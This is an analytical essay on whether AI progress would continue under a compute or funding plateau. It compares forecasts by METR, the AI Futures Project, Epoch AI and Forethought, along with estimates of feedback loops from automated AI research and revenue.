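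Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project favours the latter explanation. He argues that from 2024 laboratories rapidly expanded reinforcement learning, in which models practise tasks and learn from the results. It started with a small share of training compute, so laboratories could expand it for a while by shifting compute to it, but not once it takes up most of the total. He therefore expected growth to fall back towards its long-run average. If he is right, total compute growth is still the better guide to the years ahead, and the proportional rule may only have missed a temporary burst.

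If the faster pace lasts, the delays shrink, because the forecast implies no delay for milestones reached before compute growth slows. Faster growth up to 2028 would bring the arrival of one-month tasks closer to the start of that slowdown, particularly at a 50 percent success rate.

OpenAI's spending plans suggest a slowdown one year earlier than forecast. Its planned compute spending for 2026 is 3.1 times that of 2025, which is in line with the old trend after accounting for cheaper chips. But its projected total spending for 2027 would let its compute grow only about 2.4x that year. Under the proportional rule, the time horizon would then double about every ten months instead of every seven. Total spending is only a rough proxy for research compute, and OpenAI could give research a larger share, though its flat revenue in autumn 2026 makes that harder.

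A flat budget would be far worse than either plan. Under the proportional rule, the time horizon would double about every two years if compute grew 1.4x a year.

### Forecasts that include slower inputs

Older forecasts often treated software progress as independent of funding. In Epoch AI's *direct approach interactive model*, algorithmic efficiency grows at a baseline rate until it nears a fixed limit, while the model calculates investment separately. A user could therefore set investment growth to zero without slowing algorithmic progress, which contradicts the counter-argument.

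In *GATE* (2025), a later Epoch AI model, investment determines the stock of effective compute, which determines how much work AI can automate, and the resulting economic growth funds more investment. A plateau can then end by itself if AI raises output enough to attract new money. That would require existing AI to be useful enough to the wider economy already, which investors would be doubting. According to the AI Futures Project, the model predicts artificial general intelligence in 2034 with its median settings.

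Such considerations have changed the AI Futures Project's own model more. The earlier version predicted a "superhuman coder", an AI system that programs better and much faster than a lab's best engineers, in January 2027. The December 2025 version moved the date to December 2031. The project breaks down the five-year delay roughly as follows.

| Change to the model | Added delay |
|---|---|
| AI speeds up research less before full automation, partly because software gets harder to improve | about 2 years |
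| Slower growth in compute and staff | about 1 year |
| Experimental compute added as an input to research | about 1 year |
| Other updated estimates, mostly of the time-horizon trend | about 1 year |

The first change corrected the earlier version's implicit assumption that software efficiency doesn't get harder to improve, which amounts to a β of zero. The assumption is easy to make, and the forecasters write that they had not noticed it. With β at zero, efficiency would grow twice as fast forever if AI systems made research permanently twice as fast, and a plateau in research effort would not slow algorithmic progress.

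Kwa wrote METR's note partly to see whether a model simpler than the AI Futures Project's, with 8 parameters instead of 33, gives similar results. It uses the Jones equation with people and compute as inputs, and AI gradually takes over research tasks from the people. Kwa assumes that human staff doubles every year until 2029 and then grows 10 percent a year. He assumes that compute grows 2.6x a year until 2029 and then 2x, a rate that falls gradually to 1.25x by 2058. He chose the later figures to approximate the AI Futures Project's path, so the two forecasts share much of their slowdown.

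Using the middle of Kwa's ranges, the formula for steady growth implies that, without automation, that slowdown would cut efficiency growth from about 3.4x a year before 2029 to 2.2x just afterwards and 1.3x once compute growth has fallen to 1.25x. But in his median forecast, AI does more than 99 percent of AI research and development in 2032.

Slowing hiring from 2x a year to 1.1x hardly matters beside the gain from automation, because the remaining researchers concentrate on the tasks that AI can't do. When AI handles half of the tasks, each researcher counts as two, and when it handles 90 percent, each counts as ten. In the simulations, the value of β and the speed at which better models lead to more automation had by far the largest effects on the date. Even with β at 0.9, the median date is 2034.

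| Forecast | How inputs slow | Can AI replace researchers? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whitfill and colleagues | OpenAI's planned compute growth falls from about 2028 | No | One-month tasks at 50 percent success in 2033, not 2029 |
| METR | Staff growth falls to 10 percent after 2029, and compute growth gradually to 1.25x | Yes, up to nearly all tasks | 99 percent of AI research automated in 2032 |
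| AI Futures Project | Compute and staff growth both fall over time | Yes | Superhuman coder at the end of 2031, about a year later because of slower inputs |

### Why the forecasts differ

The dates in the table are for different achievements, so they can't be compared directly. An agent that completes half of all month-long tasks might still be a poor replacement for a laboratory's researchers, or it might automate most of their work if humans check the results. The delays are a better comparison, ranging from about one year to seven.

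The forecasts differ partly because they measure the delay against different baselines. Whitfill and colleagues compare slower compute growth with an unbroken trend. The AI Futures Project compares its new estimates of compute and staff with its old ones, which may already have included some slowing. Its one-year figure is therefore probably smaller than the delay it would find against a trend that never slowed.

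The forecasts also treat the time horizon differently. Whitfill and colleagues assume that each doubling takes the same increase in effective compute. The AI Futures Project expects doublings to get easier, because an AI that outdid people at every task would have no limit on its time horizon, so fewer of the gains have to come after inputs slow. Assuming equal doublings, with his other settings unchanged, delayed Kokotajlo's date for fully automated coding by five years to 2034. With the faster four-month doubling, the date was 2030. Kwa left time horizons out of his model because he objects to relying on this setting, which he says can move the date from 2028 to 2049.

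The effect of slower compute growth also depends on whether AI labour contributes to research. If compute is the only input, a laboratory gains nothing from a million AI researchers, and slower compute growth has its full effect. Kwa instead uses a Cobb-Douglas function, under which extra labour always helps. He acknowledges that this choice, unlike most of his others, makes the dates earlier, but thinks it matters little because the ratio of labour to compute changes by no more than 10x to 100x in the period he covers.

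Slower growth in inputs also makes forecasts less certain about late dates. The AI Futures Project told a reader that missing an early date adds many years of uncertainty, partly because it projects that compute and staff will grow more slowly over time. One of its forecasters, Eli Lifland, put his median for automated coding in mid-2032 but his 90th percentile in 2085. If money and people run short before AI has automated research, the remaining progress could take decades.

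All of these forecasts describe a gradual slowdown, and their timing is optimistic. Epoch AI's *AI 2030* projects that compute and investment can keep growing exponentially until 2030, but lists a change in investor sentiment among the most credible reasons they might not. Whitfill and colleagues assume that compute grows at nearly its old rate until 2028, and in Kwa's forecast it is still doubling every year in 2030. Kwa assumed that AI did between a quarter and a half of research tasks in January 2026, making each researcher equivalent to between 1.3 and 2 researchers without AI. If budgets stopped growing in 2027, AI would probably be automating much less research by then than it does in Kwa's forecast when inputs slow, and each year of the plateau would delay the compute needed to automate more.

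## Could automated research keep progress going without more money?

The main counterargument is that AI systems could supply the growth in research effort that a laboratory can no longer afford. Better software lets the same chips run more copies of a model, and some of their research will make the next model cheaper or more capable.

Whether this loop can replace additional funding depends on its strength. If doubling efficiency adds enough AI labour for the laboratory to double it again in the same time, progress continues at a constant pace on a fixed stock of chips. Each doubling takes longer than the last if the added labour contributes less than that, and less time if it contributes more.

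### The condition for a self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues call it a self-sustaining acceleration when AI progress speeds up without any growth in staff or compute. In their paper of September 2026 they show that this happens if:

returns to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

The first factor is r, the second is how much more research a laboratory does when its models become a little more capable, and the third is how much more capable the models become when efficiency rises.

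They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher on it than Claude Opus 4.7. They take r to be 1 and estimate from Epoch AI's data that doubling a model's training compute raises its score by about 4.5 points. Their formula uses natural logs, so this becomes about 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural log of compute. They assume that doubling efficiency has the same effect as doubling compute.

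With r at 1 and the third factor at 6.5, the second must be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so a one-point rise in capability must lift research productivity by at least 15 percent. At that threshold, a 10 percent rise in efficiency makes models about 0.6 points more capable, which raises research effort by about 10 percent, just enough to offset the greater difficulty of the next improvement.

One estimate of how close the laboratories are starts from February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, together with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Studies at that time had not clearly shown that AI helped engineers. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic engineers have since said in a company survey that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 percent per point, compounded, so the loop is a little over half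 as strong as it needs to be.

Even 9 percent is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and it describes people's own tasks, which are only part of research. If labour has a weight of a third in research effort, making every researcher four times as productive multiplies effort by only 1.6, or 3 percent per point.

The threshold is just as uncertain, because it depends on r. If efficiency has been growing 10x a year, r is about 2, the threshold falls below 8 percent, and the 9 percent estimate would already exceed it. If r is 0.6, the threshold rises to 26 percent. The 6.5 figure also depends on better algorithms helping equally at every scale, but experiments by Gundlach and colleagues contradict this. Cunningham and colleagues call the exercise very rough and say they have almost no evidence for the second factor.

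They do think the loop is getting stronger. They say the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, but they don't quantify either. They also cite Anthropic's comparison of AI research decisions made by its models and by human researchers. Claude models released in 2025 made the better decision half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64 percent of the time in April 2026.

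Their formulas allow a second estimate, based on what laboratories spend on research inference. If a laboratory divides its budget sensibly, the second factor equals research inference's share of research spending, multiplied by 0.15 to 0.3. To reach the threshold, that share would have to be at least half at the high end of the range, and all of research spending at the low end.

Coding agents probably take up only a small share of OpenAI's research compute. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) reports that a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth of coding agents a day in October, at the prices outside customers pay. If OpenAI had 2,000 researchers who all used that much, their usage would be worth $46 million a day at those prices but would cost OpenAI perhaps $7 million. If half of the $50 billion that OpenAI planned to spend on compute in 2026 went to research,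 that would be about $68 million a day, and agents would take about a tenth of it.

### Why the estimates disagree

That calibration describes AI as laboratories use it now. Other estimates cover the strength the loop would have if AI did all the research work while the stock of chips stayed fixed. That strength is r multiplied by the weight of labour in research and by the number of times AI labour doubles when efficiency doubles.

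Anson Ho is among those who doubt that automated research could keep progress going without more money, mainly because research depends heavily on experiments. His figures with Whitfill imply a feedback loop with a strength of only 0.32 if each doubling of efficiency adds one doubling of AI labour.

Greenblatt thinks there is roughly an even chance that software progress could accelerate on a fixed stock of chips for long enough to deliver about five years' worth of algorithmic gains. He gives labour a weight of 0.6 and thinks the labour behind recent progress grew only 1.6x a year, because new hires were less good on average and people working in parallel duplicate one another's work. Slower labour growth implies higher returns to labour, since a smaller increase in labour produced the same progress.

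A reader pointed out an error in Greenblatt's original calculation, and he accepted the correction. The corrected calculation gives a loop of 0.9 if efficiency grows 3.5x a year, and almost exactly 1 if it grows 4x. Greenblatt had also assumed that a doubling of efficiency adds about one doubling of AI labour. He later came to think it adds about two, because a better model is more capable as well as cheaper to run, and this change doubles the result.

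The most detailed simulation is Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). It gives an r between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. This r represents the strength of the whole loop, already allowing for fixed compute and for AI researchers getting smarter, so it is not comparable with the 0.95 for OpenAI. Forethought puts the chance that it exceeds 1 at about 60 percent.

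| Estimate | Returns to research | Weight of labour | Doublings of AI labour per doubling of efficiency | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | 0.95 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.32 |
| Greenblatt, corrected | 1.5 | 0.6 | 1 to 2 | 0.9 to 1.8 |
| Forethought | – | – | – | 0.4 to 3.6, median 1.2 |
| Cunningham and colleagues, for AI as used now | 1 | – | – | about 0.56 |

Much of the disagreement comes from how much weight to give labour and how much a smarter model is worth. Starting from Ho and Whitfill's figures, raising labour's weight to 0.6 gives a loop strength of 0.57, and counting two doublings of AI labour instead of one gives 0.63. Both changes together give 1.14, so progress accelerates only if a sceptic is wrong about both.

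In Forethought's simulation, AI replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable systems that think 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labour by 900. Software progress immediately becomes 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8, and then speeds up or slows down depending on r. Forethought finds a 60 percent chance that more than three years of AI progress would fit into one year without any new chips, and a 20 percent chance that more than ten would. It calls the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and has little confidence in the specific numbers. The model also assumes a Cobb-Douglas relationship between labour and compute, so it leaves out the hard limit that a shortage of chips might place on progress.

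### What laboratories and outsiders have measured

People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* (2025) describes a randomised trial that METR ran in 2025 with 16 experienced software developers and 246 of their own tasks. The developers took 19 percent longer when allowed to use AI tools, but believed the tools had made them 20 percent faster. By February 2026 METR thought developers probably were faster with newer tools, but Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* (2026) quotes its warning that its new data were "only very weak evidence" for the size of the speedup.

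Surveys since then show the same upward trend, with the same weakness. Technical workers surveyed by METR (2026) estimated that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026. METR's own staff, who knew about the trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR (2026) also reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that a survey of Anthropic's staff gave little evidence about overall risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were coarse.

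Measuring output by counting code doesn't rely on people's impressions, but it requires other assumptions. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) argues that if the new code is as good and as concise as the old, coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's total output. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree.

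Agents working alone have done much less. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a July 2026 METR test that used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that human contestants spend about $2,500 of labour for each 1 percent gain in speed. It gave six AI models up to $10,000 a run to improve an already well-optimised version. GPT-5.5 gained about 1 percent and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5 percent, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise.

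The laboratories' figures from the autumn are more impressive, though they mostly describe activity. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. "Led" means Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. Claude did none of the work without human involvement.

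OpenAI estimates that its agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23 percent in March. They succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code for running models. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over. OpenAI's pre-training researchers credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

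A survey question in the same update gives a better idea of the agents' value. OpenAI asked research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30 percent of their team's compute or, in a separate question, 40 percent of its headcount. In a Cobb-Douglas function, these two losses reduce research effort equally if compute has a weight of about 0.59, which is between the weights used by Ho and Whitfill and by Greenblatt. At that weight, either loss would cut research effort by about a fifth, which implies that the agents raise it by about 23 percent.

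That estimate is based on hypothetical questions about three months of work. But the respondents use the agents every day and had to weigh them against something else they need, which should discourage exaggeration.

### METR's investigation of Anthropic

The strongest evidence for a large effect comes from METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data and staff for about 11 weeks and published its findings on 5 November. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, as measured by their scores on the company's own version of the ECI (95 percent interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speedup.

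Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI but called that figure very uncertain. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the company's latest internal model made them up to 12 times as fast, which METR treated as very weak evidence. The index might exaggerate real improvement because it measures tasks whose results are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 might have been unusually slow. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion.

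Outsiders can't check most of this. Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Co-founder Sam McCandlish said that publishing it would risk "handing out a road map for others to go faster", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The result also depends on unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi accepts that, on public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once in early 2026 and otherwise kept the same pace, and adds that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress only 1.15x to 1.3x during the year.

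If training compute didn't speed up, software must account for the whole change. By Todd's round numbers, software used to supply 44 percent of progress, so making total progress 1.9 times as fast would require software to progress about three times as fast as before, with efficiency growing about 28x a year instead of 3x. In the Jones model, that takes at least three times the research effort that the old trend would have supplied.

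An agent that adds 23 percent to research effort can't do that. Anthropic's internal models may be better than OpenAI's, but probably not by enough to explain the difference. The index more likely overstates general software progress, because Anthropic's recent gains may be mostly in the kinds of tasks the index measures.

OpenAI's data show no comparable jump. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, OpenAI has progressed 16.4 points a year on its own version of the index since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's figure of 14 points a year for the frontier since late 2024. Compute growing 4x a year and efficiency growing 3x would be expected to add about 16 points a year, so OpenAI's rate can be explained without acceleration, even though its researchers were using many times more agents by the end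 of the period.

### Automated researchers need chips too

A laboratory pays for AI research agents out of the same budget as everything else, though they are cheap compared with human researchers. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, which might cost the company $360 if its margins match those Anthropic reports. But that use had risen 62 percent in a month. If research inference takes 5 percent of a laboratory's research compute and keeps growing at that rate while the total stays fixed, it would take up all of that compute in a little over six months.

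A flat budget would therefore stop the fastest growth in research effort within months. After that, the laboratory could run more agents only by making them cheaper or taking chips from experiments. In September, OpenAI said that compute could become a more important constraint as other bottlenecks ease, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026). Experiments per active researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI linked the rise to more available compute as well as to its agents.

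Agents can reduce the compute that experiments waste by finding bugs before a run starts and stopping runs that have gone wrong. Monitoring runs is the task at which OpenAI's agents succeed most often. These savings have a limit. If a third of experimental compute is wasted, eliminating the waste gives a laboratory a one-time increase of 50% in useful experiments.

Training compute could set a harder limit. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an algorithm helps only if the laboratory has enough training compute to exploit it. In that case, if compute stopped growing, capabilities would eventually stop improving, however good the AI researchers were. But the paper also notes that developers may have found methods that suit large scales because they expected to keep scaling. If compute stayed fixed, they would have more reason to look for methods that suit the compute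 they had.

### Better models earn more money

The usual answer to the objection is that more capable systems earn revenue, which pays for chips. Cunningham and colleagues add this loop to the research loop in a larger version of their model. Revenue from better models buys compute for training, experiments and research inference, and that compute leads to better models still. They consider it self-evident that this already happens within individual companies, but they don't estimate how strong the loop is.

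Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2x in 2024, 4.7x in 2025, and at an annualised 8x in early 2026. Cunningham and colleagues use about 3x a year as the typical rate. If capability rises 14 points a year while revenue triples, a rough estimate is that each point goes with about 8 percent more revenue.

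Suppose that, as a result, a laboratory spends 8 percent more on both training compute and research. The extra training compute would add about half a point of capability. With r at 1, the extra research would raise efficiency by 8 percent and add another half point. Each point would pay for the next, so the boom could continue at its old pace without new investors. Any contribution from automated research would then accelerate progress.

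This is close to a best case, because it assumes better models caused all the growth in revenue. Some of the growth came from businesses adopting existing AI, and that growth would run out if models stopped improving. Some came at the expense of competitors. OpenAI's revenue barely grew in autumn 2026 while Anthropic's rose 1.5x in a quarter, so a better model at one laboratory may take revenue from others without adding much to the total. If better models caused only half of the growth, each point would pay for half of the next one.

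A laboratory that loses money also has to replace its investors' money with revenue before it can expand. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue would have to rise 2.3x to maintain its spending without outside money.

Automated research might also fail to improve the capabilities that bring in revenue. In their paper, Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimising code against a clear test, from the broad ones that customers pay for. AI could rapidly get better at making training efficient, and so speed up research, without getting much better at ordinary office work or bringing in much more revenue. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment in the past three years.

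### A boost, a steady pace or an acceleration

If the loop's strength is below 1, AI speeds up research for a while, and then progress slows again. Suppose a laboratory's software is improving at three times its old pace, the rate METR's finding implies for Anthropic, when its staff and chips stop growing. Suppose also that the loop's strength is a third and β is 1. Efficiency rises 5.7x in the first year, compared with 3x on the old trend, but only 1.4x in the fifth. Over five years it rises about 41x, which is six times the gain without AI help but a sixth of the gain on the old trend. The laboratory stays ahead of the old trend for about two and a half years.

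AI that helps with only part of the work would produce the same pattern, even if the loop looked stronger at first. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt. If a laboratory uses half its training compute for a process that AI can optimise and half for one that it can't, cutting the first process's compute to zero would only double efficiency.

**Steady progress on a flat budget.** AI researchers would multiply the gain that a flat budget gets from cheaper chips. If AI does all the research labour, and each doubling of efficiency doubles the amount of that labour per chip, efficiency settles at a growth rate of:

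g_A = r × growth rate of compute / (1 − strength of the loop)

The table assumes, as before, that a flat budget buys 1.4 times as much compute every year.

| Returns to research (r) | Weight of labour | Strength of the loop | Efficiency growth without AI researchers | Efficiency growth with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.25x a year | 1.65x a year |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.14x a year | 2.3x a year |
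| 2 | 0.33 | 0.66 | 1.57x a year | 7.2x a year |
| 2 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.31x a year | Accelerates |

In the first row, automated research roughly doubles the rate of progress on a logarithmic scale, but the laboratory still improves at less than half its former pace of 3x. The third row comes closest to fully replacing the boom because it combines an r of 2 with efficiency that had been growing 10x a year. These rates all assume that AI has taken over every research task, which no laboratory had achieved by November 2026.

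If the loop is stronger than 1, a laboratory with a flat budget would progress faster every year, and a funding plateau would matter only if it delayed AI becoming able to do the research. The acceleration would eventually end. Forethought assumes that returns to research fall as software approaches its physical limits, and guesses that efficiency could improve by a factor of between a million and ten million billion after AI takes over research. At those limits, further progress would again depend on how many chips a laboratory could buy.
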